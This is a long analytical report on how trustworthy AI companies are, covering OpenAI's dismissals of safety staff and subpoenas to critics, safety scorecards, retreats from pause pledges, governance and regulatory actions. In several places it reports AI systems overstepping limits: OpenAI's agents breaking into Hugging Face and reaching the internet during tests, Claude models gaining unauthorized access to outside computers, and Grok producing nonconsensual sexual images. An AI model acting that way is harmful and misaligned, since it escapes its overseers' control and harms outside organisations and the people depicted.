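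Outsiders still don't know what information left the company, who received it, or whether OpenAI has kept other employees who did the same thing. The last would be the most useful to learn, because the charge that the firings were a pretext would be much stronger if product engineers had sent similar material to outside contractors and kept their jobs. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired others who raised safety concerns.

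In their letter, the lawmakers also cite a New York Times report that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to keep releases on schedule. The lawmakers say OpenAI left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August, which would mean Congress learned of them only because someone talked to a newspaper.

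### Subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI has also used legal demands against outside critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of a small nonprofit called Encode, publicly accused the company of intimidation, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas after criticizing OpenAI. One was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said the subpoena had made it hard for the group to buy insurance.

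OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defense against Elon Musk's lawsuit. Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was coordinating their opposition. He also said that deputies often deliver subpoenas. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's explanation justifies some of the demands, such as the question about Musk's money, since Musk competes with OpenAI. But OpenAI also asked Encode for documents about SB 53, which had little to do with whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust. Sending such a broad request costs a large company almost nothing, but to answer it, a group with three employees may have to hire a lawyer and hand over its private discussions with allies. Even if OpenAI didn't intend to frighten anyone, it gave other small groups a reason to hesitate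 before criticizing it.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly. He wrote that he might be risking his career and warned against turning the company into "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." OpenAI made him its chief futurist a few months later, which is some evidence that employees could criticize the company and keep their jobs. Encode and the Midas Project also continued to criticize OpenAI.

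### What resignations reveal

Many safety researchers have left OpenAI. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had left. He thought most had given up individually.

Departing employees gave different reasons for leaving OpenAI, so counting every departure as a protest would overstate the evidence. Jan Leike of the Superalignment team wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence in the company. John Schulman, a co-founder who left in August 2024, said he wanted to do more hands-on research and that OpenAI had supported alignment work.

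Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, which gives them a reason to criticize OpenAI, but they may also have chosen Anthropic because it seemed safer. Researchers are easier to believe when they give up money to speak, as Kokotajlo expected to.

The departures should also be compared with normal turnover. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67 percent of its staff for two years, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 64 percent at Meta. At that rate, a typical OpenAI team would lose about a third of its members in two years. This group lost half its members much faster, which suggests a problem specific to the group, though 30 people is a small sample and Kokotajlo's number is an estimate.

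Other companies have had protest resignations too. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes a week in February 2026 when at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One of them was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a letter that "the world is in peril." Such a letter may be as much about the industry as about the employer, in which case it is weak evidence for preferring one company over another.

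The exit agreements also make any praise from people who left before OpenAI dropped its threat to their equity weak evidence, because they had a strong financial reason to offer it. When Sutskever resigned in May 2024, he seemed to suggest that safety concerns were not the reason, according to Fortune (2024). His 2023 memo about Altman had been far harsher. It is not publicly known whether the threat shaped his farewell.

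### When silence makes a company look better

A company that silences its critics may have a cleaner public record than one that lets them speak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at companies with open cultures, insiders publicly complain about safety in 90 percent of years at untrustworthy companies and 30 percent at trustworthy ones. At companies that gag their staff, the figures are 30 percent and 10 percent. An untrustworthy company that gags its staff then draws public complaints as often as a trustworthy company with an open culture, so an observer who only counts complaints would rate them equally.

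The gag mainly makes silence much weaker evidence that a company is trustworthy. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a company is untrustworthy. At a company where employees can speak freely, a year without complaints lowers that to about 3 percent, because such a year is seven times as likely if the company is trustworthy (70 percent against 10). At a gagged company, the same quiet year lowers it only to about 16 percent. A complaint raises it to 43 percent at either company, because both are three times as likely to produce one if they are untrustworthy.

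OpenAI therefore deserves little credit for how rarely former employees criticized it before May 2024. The criticism that followed is also poor evidence that the company got worse, because part of the increase came from OpenAI releasing people from agreements that restricted criticism. Former employees later signed an open letter against the restructuring (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*), and The OpenAI Files includes dozens of their accounts. Marking OpenAI down for the volume of that criticism would penalize it for releasing people from those agreements.

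Anyone comparing AI companies should find out what each one's exit agreements say before counting its critics, because a non-disparagement clause can keep former employees from criticizing the company publicly. Sworn testimony and internal documents are less affected, since such a clause does not excuse a witness from answering in court. Observers also need separate evidence of suppression, such as a contract or a pattern of dismissals, because no company could ever clear its name if they treated every year without criticism as proof of a cover-up.

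### How the dismissals affect the 2024 repairs

Releasing former employees from the old agreements still has value. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a detailed public criticism about a week after losing their jobs, which would have been much riskier under those agreements. Current employees also had some freedom to speak. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them had signed a July 2026 petition in favor of slowing AI development.

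The dismissals do more to weaken the Raising Concerns Policy. A ban on retaliation reassures staff only if they believe managers won't find another reason to fire them. If OpenAI's account is right, the policy is intact, but employees have reason to fear the rules on sensitive information. If the three dismissed employees are right, the company has replaced a threat to people's equity with a threat to their jobs, and its earlier correction is much weaker evidence that its attitude to critics changed.

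The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations. Publishing such rules would take little effort and would let outsiders judge the next dismissal against them.

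## How scorecards turn company records into grades

Few people have time to read the court filings, safety policies and news reports about even one AI company. Several groups therefore publish scorecards that grade companies on the same questions. OpenAI has come second of nine companies on one scorecard and first of 16 on another. On a third, it is last among the six companies graded every year since 2023. The results differ mainly because the scorecards measure different things.

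### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute published its fourth edition in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator, for example, is whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. Most of the evidence came from company documents, test results and news reports. The staff also used a 35-question survey to ask about matters that companies seldom publish.

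Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies. Each expert graded only the domains they knew about, using a written standard for each letter. In governance, for example, a C means "Basic accountability mechanisms; limited clarity or inconsistent application." The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one expert could give the most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

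OpenAI scored 2.28. The table compares its grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's edition of July 2025:

| Domain | Indicators in 2026 | What it covers | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and outsiders | C | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published plans for managing severe risks | C | C+ |
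| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI as capable as people or more so | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | C- | C |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, incident reporting, positions on regulation | B | B- |
| Overall | 37 | Average of the six domains | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |

The 2026 index gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its tables and C+ in its text. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C when rounded down and a C+ when rounded to the nearest grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, which is the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 2.01. A C+ would have matched the grade of Anthropic, which scored 2.66. The tables also mark the C as a fall from OpenAI's C+ in December 2025, but this apparent decline depends on 0.02 points.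 The numerical scores are safer to use than the letter grades, but they are not precise either. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

### What the average hides

OpenAI's lowest grade was a D+ for existential safety. An F would have lowered its score in that domain by about 1.3 points and its overall score by about 0.22, to 2.06, which is still a C. Raising its information sharing grade from a B- to an A would have made up the whole loss. A company can therefore offset having no plan for controlling very capable AI by publishing more documents.

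A business buying office software may not mind if strong grades in some domains offset weak ones in others. For someone worried about catastrophe, the lowest grade in a relevant domain is more useful, because good disclosure doesn't make up for losing control of a model. That grade is D+ for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Averaging can also hide a decline. OpenAI's overall score rose by 0.18 in a year while its grade for current harms fell from a B to a C. The fall may partly reflect two indicators the institute added in 2026, on safety incidents and military use. But *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that scores in this domain had already dropped considerably by December 2025, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager should care more about that fall than about the overall rise.

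Some of the grades rest on allegations. In discussing current harms, the reviewers cited the Raine family's claim that OpenAI had removed safeguards over time. No court has ruled on that claim. An observer who marks OpenAI down for the lawsuit and again for the grade would count the lawsuit twice.

### A written policy and a track record

Three of the institute's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and what has happened to employees who spoke up. OpenAI's C in governance may therefore depend more on how it handles employees' complaints than on its board.

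The institute's staff judged the quality of each policy by scoring it from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawn partly from an international standard and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. They grouped the points under five headings. OpenAI got 8 for its reporting channels, 7 for protection against retaliation, 6 for its investigations, 6 for rules specific to AI, and 0 for checking that the system works. The average is 5.4, just below Google's 5.6 and Anthropic's 5.7.

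The individual points are more useful than the average, which was 5.4 for OpenAI. OpenAI got full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days. It got 0 for protecting employees who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google each got 10. Four months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI fired three safety employees in a dispute that partly concerned their contact with outside safety groups. The 0 doesn't show who was right, and better wording might not have covered what the three did. But it pointed to a gap in OpenAI's rules before the dispute began, which the average didn't reveal.

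The reviewers judged OpenAI's track record to be worse than its written policy. Under the institute's guidance, evidence from the last 24 months should count double, to reward companies that reform. OpenAI's threat to departing employees' equity became public in May 2024, so it had just passed the 24-month limit when evidence collection closed. The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 was recent enough to count double. A sudden cut-off is simple to apply, but the risk of new misconduct among financial advisers faded gradually over nine years, which suggests that evidence should also lose weight gradually.

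### Why OpenAI came first on its White House promises

In 2023, OpenAI and other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30. The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent.

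Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. Leaving out leaks and press reports treats companies alike, since each controls what it publishes, but no company can then lose a point over something only its critics have revealed. Two of the indicators measure whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams and advances safety research. Wang and colleagues therefore could not use Fortune's May 2024 report that OpenAI had deprived its Superalignment team of computing power, although it appeared during the period the study covers.

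The commitments also have little to do with how a company governs itself. None of the 30 indicators covers whether the directors can control the chief executive, whether managers tell the directors the truth, or what departing employees must sign. OpenAI's board fired and rehired Sam Altman during the study's period, and neither event could affect its score. OpenAI can document tests and run bug bounties better than its rivals even if its directors distrust its chief executive. Its first place is reasonable evidence that it does many of the specific things it promised the White House, but weak evidence about promises that would limit its managers' power or its investors' profits.

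A low score in this study can also mean only that a company didn't disclose what it does. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got 0. Some of them may have good security but prefer not to reveal details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything.

### Ratings of policies and transparency

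In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI rated 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, judging only the text. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and the median company 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best of the 12 frameworks' provisions on each criterion would have scored only 51 percent.

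SaferAI gave companies more credit for writing "we will" than "we may consider," and it did not check whether they followed their own rules. Its scores therefore measure how easily outsiders could catch a company breaking a promise more than whether the company keeps it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that this still matters, because it was about an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework. But critics can find more violations when a company's rules are strict, so its record can look worse even though its rating is higher.

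*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's research center CRFM, grades companies only on transparency. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about topics such as training data and how people use their models. OpenAI's score fell 14 points from the year before, while the average fell 17 points to 41. Stanford made the test harder that year, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a company disclosed less. But among the six companies scored in every edition, OpenAI dropped from second place in 2023 to last in 2025.

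IBM came first in the Stanford index, with 95 points for openness about its model. But it was one of the companies that Wang and colleagues gave 0 for protecting model weights, because it disclosed nothing about how it guards them.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman (2025), who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Stein-Perlman listed actions that would reduce the danger and scored seven companies on them. OpenAI got 32 percent for sharing information about risks and 0 for planning for dangerous abilities that might arrive soon. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted that he didn't feel "great about the numbers" and described the site as mostly a collection of information. A reader asked what a score of 50 percent would mean. The question applies to all of these scorecards, since a company with 50 percent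 is not half as likely to cause a disaster as one with 0. The site has had no updates since September 2025.

These scorecards share some sources and contributors. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-framework domain, and AI Lab Watch's list of published research for its existential-safety domain. Two of the four people behind the White House study also worked on earlier editions of the Stanford index. If OpenAI does well on several scorecards, an observer should not treat each result as independent evidence.

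Disagreements between scorecards can be more informative. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. They explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, and that other scorecards also count safety research and documents about particular models. The SaferAI rating is therefore more useful for holding a company to its word, and the broader scorecards are more useful for learning what safety work it has done.

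### What disclosure is worth

All five scorecards reward companies for publishing information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful, which is a serious weakness in judging candor. OpenAI's B- for information sharing is based on how much it publishes and which positions it takes, so a company could earn the same grade with misleading documents.

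Writing a good policy takes little effort, so untrustworthy companies do it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of trustworthy AI companies and 75 percent of untrustworthy ones publish a good whistleblowing policy. Seeing such a policy would lower an observer's estimate that a company is untrustworthy only from 20 percent to about 17 percent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, so disclosure still reveals something about a company's priorities.

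The Future of Life Institute's web page for its index lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort." A score raised that way is weak evidence that a company has changed. But some of the suggestions would take much more effort. For example, the institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group, which would mean giving up something of value.

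Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI told the institute how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It admitted that outsiders had finished testing "only" after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI to assess such risks earlier, but gave no such advice to companies that had not disclosed this information. This may teach companies to leave questions blank. In the Stanford index, the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, though Stanford also approached a different set of companies.

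The AI Safety Index gives a company 0 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy if the company publishes nothing about it. This is reasonable because a company with a good policy has good reason to publish it. Retaliation is harder to grade when no cases have been reported, as with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted the lack of incidents. A grade based on the lack of reports can't show whether a company treats its critics well or whether they are afraid to speak.

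### The publishers' own aims

The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the index to create "reputational pressure." It also campaigns for AI regulation, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar nationwide US campaign. It promotes a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The grades reflect some of these aims. A company earns credit for endorsing the superintelligence statement, answering the institute's survey and supporting safety regulation, which are three of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, the three would make up 5 percent of the overall score, so they can't explain much of the gap between OpenAI and the failing companies.

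The military-use indicator also depends on a judgment people disagree about. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the reviewers' concerns are not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe. A reader who thinks AI companies should help their country's armed forces could reasonably ignore that indicator.

A group that wants regulation benefits when every company gets a poor grade. That could make the grades too harsh overall, but it gives the institute little reason to favor one company over another. This possible bias matters more to a legislator using the index to decide whether the industry needs new laws than to a customer using it to choose between OpenAI and Google.

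One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, a nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest. Revanur may well have graded OpenAI fairly, and one reviewer in seven can't move an average very far. But outsiders can't check whether the grading was fair, because the individual grades are confidential.

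SaferAI says in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* that it wants to improve how AI companies manage risk and make them more accountable. It helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework, which then came third of the 12 SaferAI rated. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so a skeptical reader can regrade G42's framework from the text.

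### First place just before the break-in

The July index ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment. Axios had reported the results by July 7, and four days later OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The break-in does not by itself show that the grade was worthless.

The lead was already narrow, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got a C+. The reviewers had detailed evidence about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model, which the company and outside groups had tested for hacking ability, help with biological weapons and deceptive behavior. None of the six indicators measures whether a company can keep a model contained while testing it.

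In July, OpenAI was doing the kind of testing that the grade rewards. A company that runs more of these tests has more chances for one to go wrong, so it can rank first in risk assessment and still have a serious accident during a test. People who treated the grade as a measure of OpenAI's overall safety read too much into it.

The reviewers also didn't know that OpenAI staff had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, before the index's June 3 cut-off. The company didn't tell the public until August, so no method that relies on published evidence could have taken the incident into account.

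The reviewers' comments were a better warning than their ranking. They wrote that almost all companies pay too little attention to the risks of using models internally before release. The break-in happened during a test rather than everyday internal use, but it was also before release.

A serious failure at one top-graded company shows that a top grade doesn't rule out such failures, but not that the grades are useless. Suppose a top-graded company has a serious incident in 10 percent of years if the grades work, and in 20 percent, the same as every other company, if they don't. An incident is then twice as likely if the grades don't work, so someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that they were useless should raise it to 67 percent after seeing one. Settling the question would take several more such cases.

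### Whether grades predict later incidents

No published study appears to have tested whether companies with better grades go on to have fewer incidents. The study that linked companies' safety violations to later accounting trouble used data on thousands of firms, whereas the AI Safety Index now covers nine, up from six when it began in November 2024. With nine companies, the ranking by grade would have to match the ranking by later incidents closely, with a correlation of about 0.7, before a standard statistical test could rule out chance.

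In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* scored six companies' published policies against 42 practices that the British government recommended. Those scores are old enough to compare with what the companies did later, but six companies are too few to learn much from.

The data on incidents are also poor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that reports of AI incidents are increasing, but there are no standardized data for tracking matters such as privacy and fairness over time. Many incidents become public only if the company reports them. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed how 13 companies document their models' effects after release, including whether they report incidents. A company that reports every incident would look worse in a simple count than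 one that hides them, and a study using that count could conclude that good grades predict bad conduct.

To test fairly whether grades predict serious incidents, researchers would have to define a serious incident in advance and use only grades given before the incidents occurred. They would count incidents from sources the companies don't control, such as reports from victims and regulators, and adjust for how many users each company has and how many risky tests it runs. Since July 2026 the AI Safety Index has counted past incidents in its grades, so OpenAI's next grade may fall because of the Hugging Face break-in. That drop would not be evidence that the index's grades predict incidents.

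## How OpenAI's record compares with those of other AI companies

Nobody can yet show that a company's grade predicts its later incidents, so anyone comparing AI companies has to look at what each one has done. The same four questions apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: did the company keep its safety commitments, who can overrule its managers, how does it treat critics, and what have courts and regulators found?

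### The retreat from pause pledges

Anthropic made the strongest promise to pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels, each with required safeguards. Under the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update to date. Anthropic now separates the precautions it will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding and promises to grade in public. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on its models' risks.

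Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards planned for the most capable models. It also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

The first reason is persuasive, but the third is weaker than it looks. If no company can build the safeguards alone, the old policy required Anthropic to stop at that point. The difficulty explains why keeping the promise would have required a large sacrifice, but a promise to pause matters in just that situation.

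Anthropic made the change openly, announcing it before its models reached the higher levels. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. One of them says Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy was the explicit promise to hold the company to. If so, the company encouraged people to rely on a commitment it later dropped.

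OpenAI's retreat came earlier and was narrower. In April 2025 it added a clause to its safety framework saying that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It reasoned that strict rules at one company do less good once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere.

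Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, listed pausing development or deployment as a possible response when safeguards weren't ready. In February 2025 the company said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, arguing that some precautions do society little good unless everyone takes them. The Future of Life Institute concludes that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its pause commitments.

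In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model whose risk was "critical" if it couldn't reduce the danger. The institute's reviewers say Meta has since retreated too. They say all the developers reason that a company need not apply its rules strictly when its competitors don't.

How far each company retreated depends mostly on how much it had promised. Anthropic gave up the most because it had made the firmest commitments. xAI had little to give up. Its framework sets thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. Counting broken pledges would favor xAI because it never made a serious pledge.

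After weakening their pledges, Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and OpenAI slowed training in August 2026 because of its next model's hacking abilities. Both companies and Google DeepMind's chief executive now support slowing or pausing AI development if others do the same. The institute points out that these offers don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

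A pledge is also easier to enforce when the law requires the company to follow it. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode criticizes Anthropic for writing a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Calvin's claim that this second document contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both the document and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, it would be harder to accuse Anthropic of breaking SB 53 than it was for the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI, so a lack of such complaints against Anthropic would be weak evidence about its conduct.

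### Late safety reports

In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests. A short report appeared about three weeks later and a fuller one near the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the transparency promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and had treated the first release as experimental.

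Google's label is a poor excuse, because the public could already use the model. But Google was not unusual. OpenAI released its deep research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. It released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report the following month. The episode is a reason to trust publication promises less across the industry, but it shows little difference between Google and OpenAI.

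### Who can overrule management

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body with a public mission has legal power over the board. At the other three companies, voting control rests mainly with founders.

| Company | Who controls the shareholder votes | Separate check on management |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No single shareholder | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors, and its safety committee can stop a release |
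| Anthropic | A company owned by the co-founders, with 50.1 percent on general matters after the stock listing | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of directors |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders, with just over half | Unclear which internal body could stop a release without top executives |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 percent | Its safety framework gives the board no power over releases |
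| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Its safety framework names no advisory, audit or oversight body |

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. It designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in Anthropic would choose most of the company's directors. Existing trustees pick new trustees after consulting Anthropic. OpenAI's Foundation looks weaker than the Trust because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, which they oversee.

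Anthropic's stock-market filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), makes the Trust look less powerful. Just before the listing, Anthropic will issue a special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including electing the directors the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust could restrain a chief executive who had lost the founders' support, but probably not a united group of founders and staff. OpenAI's nonprofit board lost to that kind of united opposition in 2023.

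In a late 2025 essay on LessWrong, the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin argued that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. He accused its leaders of working to weaken AI regulation, and of pushing the frontier of AI forward after giving people the impression that the company would not. Many Anthropic employees have disputed that the company broke a promise about the frontier, and outsiders can't settle that argument without an agreed text of what was promised. The criticism of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is stronger because readers can check it against the company's legal documents.

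Calvin's more recent complaints also cover lobbying. Anthropic had given Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law, and Calvin said the bill would make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, and answered with a list of choices that had cost it money, including supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, not selling to companies based in China, and giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees the costs were real but thinks other considerations forced some of these choices. A costly choice is better evidence than a mission statement, but a list compiled by the chief executive leaves out the times the company put profit first.

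xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023, with a stated purpose of creating a positive impact on society. In May 2024 it quietly gave up that status. According to the institute, it then described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in its court case against OpenAI, from November 2024 until at least May 2025. The lawyers may have copied an outdated description. Even so, the company gave a court wrong information about its own legal form during a dispute over whether a rival had abandoned its mission. OpenAI's restructuring was a larger change, but OpenAI announced it and two attorneys general reviewed it.

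Google and Meta never promised a special structure for their AI work, so they had none to abandon. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for more independence and that Google had refused. Both companies have capable managers and internal reviews, but their safety staff have no outside body to appeal to if Alphabet's founders or Zuckerberg want a product released.

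### Dismissals and gag orders at Google and Meta

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a memoir about the company, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Her 2017 severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause. Meta went to an arbitrator, who temporarily barred her from promoting the book but did not decide whether it was accurate. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and said she had been dismissed for poor performance and toxic behavior. She testified before a Senate subcommittee in April. A British member of Parliament later said that each breach of the agreement could cost her $50,000.

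OpenAI's threat to take back equity that employees had already earned was worse than Meta's more ordinary severance agreement. But Meta behaved worse in enforcing its clause against a well-known critic, while OpenAI and Anthropic both backed away from theirs in 2024. The institute concluded that this enforcement undermined a whistleblowing policy that was reasonable as written. The book is mostly about social media, but Zuckerberg still runs Meta, so the episode is relevant to what an AI researcher there could expect.

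The best-known dispute at Google is over a research paper. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She says Google fired her. Google said she had offered to resign unless it met certain conditions, and that it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

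When OpenAI dismissed safety staff in 2024 and 2026, it said each time that it was protecting confidential information, while the employee said the real issue was safety or ethics. Companies do have secrets, and disputes over confidentiality naturally arise when researchers talk to outsiders. But because the same pattern has appeared at two companies, this explanation deserves little weight without details, whether it comes from OpenAI or Google.

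Google also dismissed about 50 workers in 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. It said they had disrupted the workplace. The dismissals are better evidence of how Google handles protest than of how it treats someone who reports a dangerous model.

Outsiders know much less about xAI. Its record on critics is mostly unknown, because it has no public whistleblowing policy and few of its former employees have spoken publicly. The company does say that its employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies.

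Anthropic's public dealings with Calvin have been friendlier than OpenAI's. Amodei answered Calvin's criticism at length and thanked him for his work. OpenAI had subpoenaed him. The circumstances were different and a courteous reply is easy to give, but the contrast is still some evidence that a critic has less to fear from Anthropic.

### What courts and regulators have done

xAI has faced the most serious official action over a chatbot's output. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualized pictures of real people without their consent, including some of minors. In January the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one too and ordered xAI to stop producing the images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X said that it removed child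 sexual abuse material and had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

People could see the pictures on a public website, so the basic failure doesn't depend on any regulator's conclusion. An image tool's makers should also expect users to ask for nude pictures. The events in OpenAI's July break-in were less predictable, although the company's staff had seen warnings.

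Meta and Google have more findings against them than the younger companies do, mostly over their businesses outside AI. One reviewer for the institute called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues," citing a $375 million jury verdict. Federal judges ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in parts of online advertising. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle with families who said Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to their children's deaths or self-harm. Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

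Anthropic's main legal loss is the ruling on its library of pirated books. The US Commerce Department also ordered the company to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Both actions were based on what the models could do, not on misconduct, so they are poor evidence of whether either company keeps its word.

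### Break-ins by Anthropic's models

The Hugging Face attack is the most important item in OpenAI's record, and Anthropic has had incidents of the same general kind. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three occasions when its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers.

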